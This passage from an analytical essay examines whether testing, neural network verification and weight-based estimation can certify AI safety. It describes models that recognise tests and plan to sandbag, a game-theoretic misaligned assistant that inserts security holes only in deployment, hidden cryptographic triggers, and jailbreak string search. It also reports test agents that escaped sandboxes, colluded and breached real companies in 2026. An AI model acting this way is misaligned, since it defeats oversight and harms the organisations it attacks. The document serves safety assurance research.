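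These limits on testing don't rule out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in 1990. But operators learned this from running a great many switches for years, and a certificate has to be issued before anyone has that experience. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability that way is very difficult.

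Fixing each failure and testing again brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report figures for a military command and control system whose developers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

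A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time without trouble. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to remove one failure may alter weights that affect everything else it does, so strictly the count of clean tests has to restart from zero.

### Test inputs and real inputs

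The rule of three assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Their warning applies to the S and W in the safety claim.

Even a small mismatch between the tests and real use can exceed the risk budget. Suppose one real task in a million is of a kind that the tests left out. If nobody knows anything else about those tasks, the model might fail on all of them, so no amount of testing on other kinds can bring the upper limit on the overall failure rate below 1 in a million. That is 100 million times the risk budgeted for each task.

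Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain that testers can't try every possible execution path of a program, because the number of paths grows exponentially even in simple program logic. Any overall reliability figure is therefore a prediction from a sample, and it rests on an assumption about how errors are distributed over the untested paths. They argue that a sample of a language model's answers supports no better guarantee.

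Hostile users make the sampling problem worse because they don't choose their inputs at random. Spelda and Stritecky cite an automated method for finding strings of text that make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. Such a string might never turn up in 300 trillion ordinary requests, but an attacker with a search program could find it in an afternoon. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about this risk from a low failure rate on ordinary inputs.

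Developers respond with red-teaming, in which people or other models search for inputs that cause failures, and then train the model on what they find. In his discussion with Filan, Shah suggested that this could support a kind of guarantee: if a sufficiently clever adversary has searched and the developer has trained against its findings, the model is unlikely to fail on any input the adversary could find. Filan thought this possible but difficult, because an adversary good enough to find the important failures would need to understand a good deal about how the network works. If he is right, red-teaming good enough for a certificate would depend on analysis of the weights, so it can't replace that analysis.

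### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that the model behaves in use as it did in testing, and more tests don't necessarily help. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, or the claim that a model has some capability. They object to relying on tests for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, and a safety certificate consists largely of such claims.

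A system can behave differently under test even if it has no intentions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes both a deliberate and an unplanned case of such behaviour. Volkswagen diesel cars had software written to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. In the unplanned case, researchers evolving simulated organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they measured replication rates during particular test episodes. Without anyone designing them to, the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. Training that rewards a network for passing recognisable tests could select for the same pattern.

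Language models can also state in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an episode in which Claude 3.7, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of whether it would do so, and gave correct answers instead. The answers were honest, but they are weak evidence of how the model would act if it thought the situation was real.

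Kovařík and colleagues wrote that the models of mid-2025 scored well above zero, but not impressively, on benchmarks for this kind of awareness, and they expected steady improvement. A year later, Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models from several frontier developers attempted blackmail and leaked data in simulated companies, and distinguished test settings from deployment. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so a reviewer can't be reassured by finding no mention of a test in its output.

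Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how much a test is worth when the model might act strategically. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it passes them all. The assistant may be misaligned, meaning that it prefers to insert security holes once it is in use. They call inserting one "defecting". What the tests achieve depends on how much the misaligned assistant can tell about its situation:

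| What the assistant can tell | How it defects | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Average security holes in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because it doesn't act strategically | At random, 1% of the time | About 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| It always recognises a test | Never in tests, always in use | Certain | 10,000 |
| It can never tell | At random, about once in 1,000 tasks | 37% | 10 |
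| 1% of real tasks give themselves away, and tests never do | Only on those tasks | Certain | 100 |

In the third row, the assistant gains more from defecting more often if the company releases it, but is also more likely to fail a test. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, so the tests have a good chance of catching it, and they limit how often it defects even if they don't catch it. By the paper's formula, if the assistant values each compliant use at even 1% as much as a defection, its best policy is never to defect, because it would also lose all the compliant uses if it failed a test.

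The last row uses illustrative numbers to extend a case that Kovařík and colleagues describe. The assistant complies until it has proof that it is in use, such as a report of an event too recent for any tester to have written about. It therefore passes every test, whether there are 1,000 or 1,000 trillion. Someone who trains a model can also use cryptography to plant a trigger that testers have no practical way of finding.

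The paper counts each security hole separately, but a single defection could be catastrophic. Suppose the assistant in the third row gains only from its first defection in use. Its best defection rate is then about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, it has a 79% chance of passing the tests and, if released, a 91% chance of defecting at least once in 10,000 uses. Its overall chance of success is therefore 72%, even though it can't tell tests from real use. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would take about 3,700 tests for every use, so a developer planning 10 billion uses a year would need about 37 trillion tests, all indistinguishable from real use.

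Kovařík and colleagues present their models as illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. For simplicity, they assume that the company notices every defection, which makes testing look more effective than it is. A skilled programmer can make a security hole look like an honest mistake, and a misaligned assistant could insert such holes in every test without failing any.

The paper suggests two ways of making tests and real use harder to tell apart. The company can build more realistic tests, or it can restrict the system's inputs in real use to the kinds already tested. More capable models will help people write realistic tests but will also be better at spotting the tests' flaws, and the paper leaves open which effect will be larger. Restricting the inputs is more dependable, but it works best for systems with a narrow job, because a general-purpose agent that reads the day's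 news, for example, receives inputs that nobody could have put in a test.

### Tests with real consequences

The most realistic test would give the agent real tools and opportunities. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central difficulty in relying on an AI's motives for safety is that developers can't check that it will refuse a real chance to escape human control without giving it one. If the 300 trillion tests for the harm budget used live tools, and the system's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 100 trillion, the tests themselves would cause three catastrophes on average.

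Developers therefore use sealed environments, but these can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. The two-week training pause that OpenAI described in August followed this attack, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

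Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models released malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Nobody has described either episode as a catastrophe, but both tests were consequential runs that their developers had believed were sealed. Before first testing a dangerous model, a developer needs evidence that the seal will hold, and the results of that test can't supply it. The Hugging Face attack also shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. A reviewer who treated the 1,200 agents as separate tests would count 700 failures, but those failures were all part of the same event.

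Companies often put a model into ordinary internal use while they are still testing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available to staff from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The paper also notes that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the systems that evaluate safety. A model with access to those evaluation systems could interfere with its own safety tests.

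### Learning from smaller failures

Testing can be useful without justifying a whole certificate. Shah has argued that before any extinction-scale failure, people will see less severe failures with the same underlying cause, understand them and fix them. On this view, developers can increase a model's capability and exposure gradually and correct problems along the way. They never need to test for failures at a rate of 1 in 100 trillion, because they remove the cause while its effects are still common and mild.

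Filan's wish for an answer before deployment makes most sense if some failures happen without smaller problems appearing first as a warning. One critic of Shah's view expected highly capable systems to have different kinds of problems from weaker ones, so there might be no such warning. Another could only imagine systems that were either clever enough to hide their intentions until it was too late or too limited for the problem to arise. The disagreement is largely about whether there will be systems in between, which try to deceive developers but do it badly enough to be noticed, and whether that stage will last long enough for developers to learn from it.

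The incidents of 2026 give Shah some support. Agents got out of their test environments and did limited damage, and the developers found out and stopped to improve their controls. It also matters that the warnings came from systems already capable of breaking into real companies. Shah himself said people would probably disagree about whether developers would fix the cause or apply a superficial patch. The record is worse on that question, since the training agent reached the web after OpenAI had hardened its research environments. The agent may have used a different weakness, but fixing weaknesses one at a time doesn't change whatever makes agents look for the next one.

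In a later paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that for severe risks, developers can't wait to observe the harm before acting against it. Gradual scaling is still a sensible policy, since it finds many faults and its drawbacks are small compared with a catastrophe. But a certificate that relies on it must also assume that every cause of catastrophe first produces a smaller problem that people will notice, and testing cannot check that assumption.

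### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A more quantitative approach measures how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, even if it never gives that answer during testing. A tester can calculate the probability of any particular answer from the model's scores, and so can find, for example, that a request has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing a certain harmful answer without asking 10 billion times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) take the largest such probabilities in a sample of requests, measure how they grow with the size of the sample, and extend the trend to the far larger number of requests expected in use.

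Suppose the worst of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the harmful answer. The worst of 10,000 has a 1 in a billion chance, and the worst of 100,000 has a 1 in 100 million chance. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the worst request's chance by ten. If this continues up to 10 billion requests, the worst of them will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, which is ten times the whole yearly budget. The tester has found a serious problem by testing 100,000 requests, without seeing a failure. The rule of three would have given only an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 per request, with no indication of whether the true rate was close to it.

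This improves on counting failures, but it depends on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts over up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while the example extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. The method also needs a sample that resembles real use and a way to recognise the harmful answer in advance. It works best for failures that become gradually more likely as requests become more unusual. A model that behaves perfectly until it sees a secret phrase produces no near misses, so its trend would look excellent until a request contained the phrase.

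### Testing the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed testing the process that produces a model, meaning the code that developers write to train and align it, rather than the model itself. Testers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people. In each environment, they would run the same process from the start, release the resulting model into the simulated world and have a program check for whatever failures they fear, such as the AI taking control or someone using it to kill everyone.

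Testers can let a simulated catastrophe run to its end and see long-term consequences that they could never safely allow in reality. They can define "don't kill everyone" by checking whether everyone in the simulation is dead. The proposal might also reduce evaluation awareness, because a model trained entirely on data from a simulated world could not compare the test with the real world, as an ordinary model can. A sufficiently capable model might still notice that its surroundings were implausibly simple.

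Kalai's guarantee is statistical. If testers draw environments at random from some distribution and the process succeeds in all of them, it will probably succeed in another environment from the same distribution. The rule of three applies, with each environment counting as one test. To show that the process fails in at most 1 environment in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 environments without a failure. Each environment would involve training a model from scratch, so testing the process on a frontier model would take about 30,000 frontier training runs. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and that its efficiency needs work. Testers could use smaller models, but they would then have to assume that a process that works on small models also works on large ones.

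Littlewood and Strigini examined a similar argument about software in 1993, when companies pointed to their good development methods as evidence for a new product. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product fails. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

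The same doubt applies to the simulations. Kalai himself says that the real world has to be a plausible draw from the testers' distribution. He argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than a single careful one, which guarantees nothing if it gets the world wrong. That seems right, and a process that failed in several varied simulations should be abandoned. Success is harder to interpret, because every simulation would leave out whatever the testers don't know about the real world, and the simulated people would be programs, which might be much easier or harder to manipulate than real people.

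Anthropic has described the corresponding goal for real models as running an alignment process that appears to succeed and being justifiably confident that the model is aligned. It thinks researchers are unlikely to reach an adequate version of this goal in time, and even less likely to know that they have. Kalai's proposal would give them one way to find out, but it would require simulating a world well enough that a process that works in the simulation also works in the real world.

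## Proving a property for every input

Tests show how a network behaves only on the inputs tried. Neural network verification uses the network's weights to prove that the output has a stated property for every input in a given range. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, or on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. A verifier is a program that returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or neither if it runs out of time. Verifiers work well on small networks, but the properties they can prove are far narrower than a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe.

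### Bounding a small network

The main methods all work on the absolute-value network, y = relu(x) + relu(−x). If x is between −1 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, and the verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. If x is between −1 and 1, so is −x. Each relu then gives a value between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is between 0 and 2. This upper limit is correct but twice the real maximum, because y could equal 2 only if x were 1 in one unit and −1 in the other. Interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it tracks only a range for each unit and not the input they share. Researchers call the layer-by-layer version interval bound propagation.

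Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so the second unit gives 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the maximum is 1.

A third method, linear relaxation, replaces each relu with a straight line that it never rises above. For x between −1 and 1,

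relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. The verifier gets this exact answer without any splitting because both lines are formulas in x, which preserves the link between the units. CROWN, a method from 2018, and the many methods based on it carry such lines through all the layers of a network.

A linear relaxation can still give a limit above the true maximum. For x between −1 and 1, the network h = relu(x) − relu(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1/2 and then stays flat, so its maximum is 1/2. Interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1. A linear relaxation replaces the first unit with a line above it and the second, which is subtracted, with a line below it. Any line α(x − 1/2) with α between 0 and 1 stays below relu(x − 1/2), and the best choice, α = 1/2, gives a limit of 3/4. If the verifier also splits the range at x = 0, both units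 are 0 on the left. On the right, the first unit equals x, and choosing α = 1 gives x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2, the true maximum.

The best verifiers propagate lines, adjust slopes such as α to make the limit as tight as possible, and split into cases only where the limit is still too loose to prove the property.

These methods can find the fault that testing missed in the absolute-value network after someone added a third unit, relu(x − 1000). Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2,000 for x between −2,000 and 2,000. A verifier would find a counterexample such as x = 2,000, where y is 3,000. If the stated range were only −1 to 1, the extra unit would always be 0, and the verifier would prove the property for every input in that range. The proof would not cover inputs outside it.

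### Why exact answers can be expensive

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative over the range being checked. Each undecided unit allows two cases, so k of them can produce 2ᵏ cases, which is about a billion when k is 30.

All of those cases can really occur. The small network

f(x) = 2 relu(x) + 2 relu(−x) − 1

folds the range from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original width. Ten copies of f in a row make a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, and twenty copies make one with about a million. Interval arithmetic avoids counting the pieces, but its limit roughly doubles with every copy. After ten copies it allows outputs up to 2,047, although the true maximum is still 1. Linear relaxation gives exactly 1 at every depth in this example, so a better bound can sometimes save a verifier from examining the pieces.

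In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that exactly verifying whether a property holds for every input to a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, an input that violates the property. But no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible.

Proving a property for every input is hard because a network can encode a difficult logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) gives 1 when the choice breaks this condition and 0 when it satisfies it. A network with one such unit for each condition, and two more for each variable to exclude values between 0 and 1, has an input that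 breaks no condition exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four programs solved all 100, although 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations of values. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. But a certificate needs an answer for one particular network, and a reviewer can't know in advance whether that network is an easier one. The theorem also covers only a single forward pass over a bounded range. For a program that loops with unlimited memory, some questions have no general method of solution, however slow.

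### How large the verified networks are

Thirteen programs took part in the 2026 competition, each running on a rented cloud machine. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses propagated lines with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five groups of problems show the range of sizes:

| Network | Weights | Property | Result | Time allowed |
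|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded region | 6 proved, 6 refuted | About 20 minutes in total |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules linking five flight measurements to the advice given | 139 proved, 47 refuted | 116 seconds each |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays correct if each colour value shifts by at most 1/255 | 123 proved, 77 undecided | 100 seconds each |
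| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | The label stays correct under small changes to the image | 139 proved, 38 refuted, 23 undecided | 100 seconds each |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct under changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 proved | 6 hours in total |

Verification methods have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

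A model with one trillion weights is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. Its weights alone would fill 2 terabytes, while the winner's GPU had 24 gigabytes of memory. But difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many units stay undecided over the range and how much precision the bounds lose on the way through. If only one pixel changes, most units in a large network may hardly be affected. The winning program proved everything it was asked about VGGNet16 but left more than a third of the problems unresolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

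Transformers matter most for a certificate, because current language models are transformers. In their characteristic step, attention, each token draws on the other tokens according to a set of weights. A function called softmax computes these weights from scores and makes them add up to 1. If there are two scores, each between 0 and 1, then each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic allows both weights to be 0.73 at once, for a total of 1.46, which is the same kind of error as the bound y ≤ 2 in the absolute-value network. A large model repeats attention in many layers, and the loose bounds from each layer carry into the next.

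Two 2026 papers try to reduce this loss of precision. *Vertex-Softmax* aims for tighter bounds by optimising over softmax exactly, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* carries the constraint that attention weights add up to 1 into later steps. The second paper extends certificates for small neighbourhoods of single inputs to BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million weights, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. Its guarantee seems to rely partly on a correction factor checked against samples, and if so, it is not a proof. GPT-2 is about 8,000 times smaller than a trillion-weight model.

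The α,β-CROWN team had also simplified the competition's transformers, giving them only two or three layers and replacing one standard component with another that is easier to verify. A rival program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result is hard to interpret because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the problems, had left out the images for which it found counterexamples. A program that answered "proved" every time without checking would probably have scored just as well. There is no evidence that ACT's answers to these problems were wrong, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

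Training a network to be easier to verify usually lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One that had to withstand shifts of 2/255 in each colour value labelled 84% of images correctly, with proofs for 66%. Another, which had to withstand shifts of 8/255, labelled 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Making the first network wider raised its accuracy from 84% to 85%, but lowered the share of images with proofs from 66% to 60% and more than doubled the share of problems still unsettled after 1,000 seconds. A general-purpose model trained to be provable might therefore be considerably less capable than its competitors.

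### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, another strong program, gave 94 such answers. One false answer in more than 3,000 is a good record for a research tool, but that rate is about three times the illustrative yearly harm budget of 1 in 10,000. A reviewer would therefore need evidence that the particular proof is correct, in addition to the program's general record.

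The program in second place, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. Programming agents could make verifiers much cheaper to build, but the reviewer has even more reason to want a proof that someone can check separately if an AI system wrote the program that certifies AI systems.

The organisers hope eventually to require every program to output such a proof. A small, simple checker could then confirm each step, so people wouldn't have to trust the large program that found the proof. *TorchLean* (2026) works towards this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The software uses a single description of a network to run it, bound its outputs and check certificates. Proofs about exact arithmetic must also allow for GPU rounding, which can change the answer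 when an output is very close to a limit.

### Guarantees for guardrail classifiers

A small change to an image is easy to define as a slight shift in every colour value, but text has no equivalent. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" adds two letters and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase may change every word without changing the meaning.

Researchers therefore often define the range in terms of the numbers that a network uses to represent text. The competition includes a safety example in which a small network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks for medical advice. A separate language model first represents each sentence as a list of numbers. The proposers drew the smallest box containing the representations of many rewordings of a sentence, and asked whether the small network classified every point in the box correctly. The best programs proved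 that it did for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The network has only about 4,000 weights, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that produces the representations.

A similar method can be used on guardrail classifiers, the components of real AI systems that flag harmful requests or answers. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers to recognise toxic text, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each classifier, a transformer turns the text into a list of numbers. A final step, the classification head, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Text that scores above some threshold counts as toxic.

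Kezins and colleagues verified only the head. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one between 1 and 2 and the other between 0 and 1, and the head multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. The lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. If that is above the threshold, so is every other possible sum. Interval arithmetic is exact here because each number appears in the sum only once, so a computer can check even a representation with thousands of numbers almost instantly.

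They drew boxes around the representations of toxic prompts from a set of 10,000, using either one large box or several smaller ones. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers, meaning that some point in a box scored below the threshold. This is not very surprising, because each classifier scored some of the toxic prompts between 0.002 and 0.07, and a box that contains such a prompt can't score above the threshold at every point.

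They then replaced the boxes with clouds of probability, fitting one or more bell-shaped distributions to the same representations. Coverage is the share of this fitted distribution that the head classifies as toxic. The optimal threshold balances missed toxic prompts against false alarms, while the cautious one is low enough to catch every toxic prompt in a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts:

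| Classifier | Coverage, optimal threshold | Toxic test prompts caught, optimal threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold | Harmless test prompts flagged, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |

Coverage is a poor guide to how well the classifiers work. Llama-3.1-8B caught every toxic test prompt and raised few false alarms, but had lower coverage than GPT-2, which missed 15 toxic prompts. This may be partly because the distribution fitted for Llama-3.1-8B ignores correlations between the numbers in its representation. Kezins and colleagues had to ignore them because the representation is so long. BERT reaches 100% coverage only at a threshold that flags more than half of the harmless prompts.

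The certified regions also consist of the classifier's internal representations, not texts. Many points in a region may correspond to no text, and a toxic text unlike the 10,000 examples may fall outside it. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single box drawn around 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the toxic prompts kept aside for checking. An attacker chooses the text, and the proof doesn't cover the billions of weights that turn it into a representation. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates cover only the head, and only kinds of harm that appear in the examples. Those examples included no requests for help with biological weapons, so the certificates provide no guarantee about such requests.

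The calculation is sound and shows that good test scores can coexist with provable gaps. But 90% coverage leaves out a tenth of a distribution that is itself an approximation, so it is far weaker than a limit of 1 in 10,000 on any real-world outcome.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Verifiers usually analyse a network's arithmetic without an explanation of how the network works. With such an explanation, the proof might be much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. A compact proof uses such an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input.

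There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. But each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so this soon becomes impossible.

A simplified version shows how an explanation helps. The network gives each number in a list a score and returns the number with the highest score. A researcher works out that the score is the number plus a residue, which depends on the rest of the list and has no obvious pattern. Instead of computing every residue, the researcher uses the sizes of the leftover weights to show that every residue lies between -r and r. The network is then certain to return the largest number if it exceeds every different number in the list by more than 2r.

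If r is 0.4, a few lines of arithmetic prove that the network picks the largest number for all 17 million inputs, an accuracy of 100%. If r is 0.6, the proof fails for lists in which some number is exactly one less than the largest, such as 12, 40, 7 and 39, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 93.9%. If r is 2.6, the guarantee falls to 72.2%. The network might be perfect in all three cases, but the proof has to count whatever the explanation leaves out as a possible error.

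Gross and colleagues found this trade-off when they built 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they called structureless noise, small deviations in the weights that fit no explanation. These deviations may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't examine each one has to assume that they all have the worst possible effect, and the allowance for error grows over successive steps.

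Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024) later extended the idea, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, to other small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful bound from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that a failed proof can be a sign of an incomplete explanation.

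A threefold speed-up on a problem with 14,400 inputs has no practical value in itself, but it would matter if the saving grew with the size of the problem, as it does in the example of the largest number. A language model can't be checked on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 500 tokens. Any proof therefore has to be compact. But nobody has an explanation of a large language model that leaves only a small part of its behaviour unexplained, and for rare catastrophes that part would have to be extraordinarily small. A compact proof that accounts for 99.9% of a model's behaviour leaves 1 task in 1,000 on which anything might happen, while the illustrative budget allows a failure in only 1 task in 100 trillion. An estimate that assumes the noise mostly cancels could do much better, but it would not be a proof.

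### From robustness to catastrophe

Most of the properties that researchers have proved for larger networks cover only inputs close to a particular one. In the transformer problems, each proof covers every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each of its 3,072 colour values. That is a lot of images, but only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all the images of that size. Most of the others are meaningless noise, which a reviewer of an image classifier can safely ignore. It is less safe to ignore strange inputs to a language model, because an attacker may be looking for them.

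Of the existing proofs, those about controllers come closest to a safety certificate. The competition's controller problems include a model of how the controlled system moves, and the property must hold in every state within bounds, not just near an example. This matches the form that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, which has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The proofs are feasible because a state consists of two to six numbers and an engineer can write down which states are unsafe. In another group of problems, about keeping a small drone stable, the world model is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

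A language agent is harder to verify in every respect. Its input is any text that may reach it, and no formula separates the answers that would contribute to a catastrophe from the rest. A reviewer could define a simple property of one forward pass, such as never giving a certain token a probability above 1%, but the model could express the same idea without that token. The harm might also depend on thousands of forward passes and the tool calls between them. The verifier would have to carry its bounds through all of them, and looseness that is tolerable in one pass could make the final bound useless.

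The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025, reached a similar judgement. It describes formal verification as offering a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The competition results of 2026 don't change this conclusion, because the largest network in the table above is an image classifier whose design dates from 2014, and the proofs about it concern small changes to 18 photographs.

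The same document suggests applying formal methods to easier targets, such as the software that contains a model or the code the model writes. One proposal is to extract some of what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code with a proof attached. The document compares this to a physicist who can write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered, but not for how she recognises her mother. A reviewer might therefore get proofs for the parts of a system that people can write down as rules, but much of what makes a general-purpose model useful, and possibly dangerous, probably can't be written down that way.

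## Estimating the probability of harm from the weights

A proof has to assume the worst about any part of a network that nobody has explained. A reviewer could instead use the weights to estimate how often the model would fail, without proving a limit on the estimate's error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing methods for this and calls the results mechanistic estimates.

Unlike testing, these estimates do not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, gives this rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If the activations of two units rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, an estimate must not rely on them doing so on other inputs.

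An example adapted from *Competing with sampling* (2025), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how strict mechanistic estimation is. A program has 20 yes-or-no inputs, so about a million possible combinations, and its structure initially suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. A tester would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs, keeps 0 as its estimate for the rest, and gets an average of about 0.0001. If the program always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimate rises to 1 only once someone provides it.

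Treating evidence this way would be unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well on exactly the inputs people try.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling, which is hard to beat because random samples are usually representative. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. If a tester runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the squared error is typically about the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that needs about as much time as those N runs and whose error is no larger. The estimator is given the weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. To stop the explanation from just containing the answer,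 ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network.

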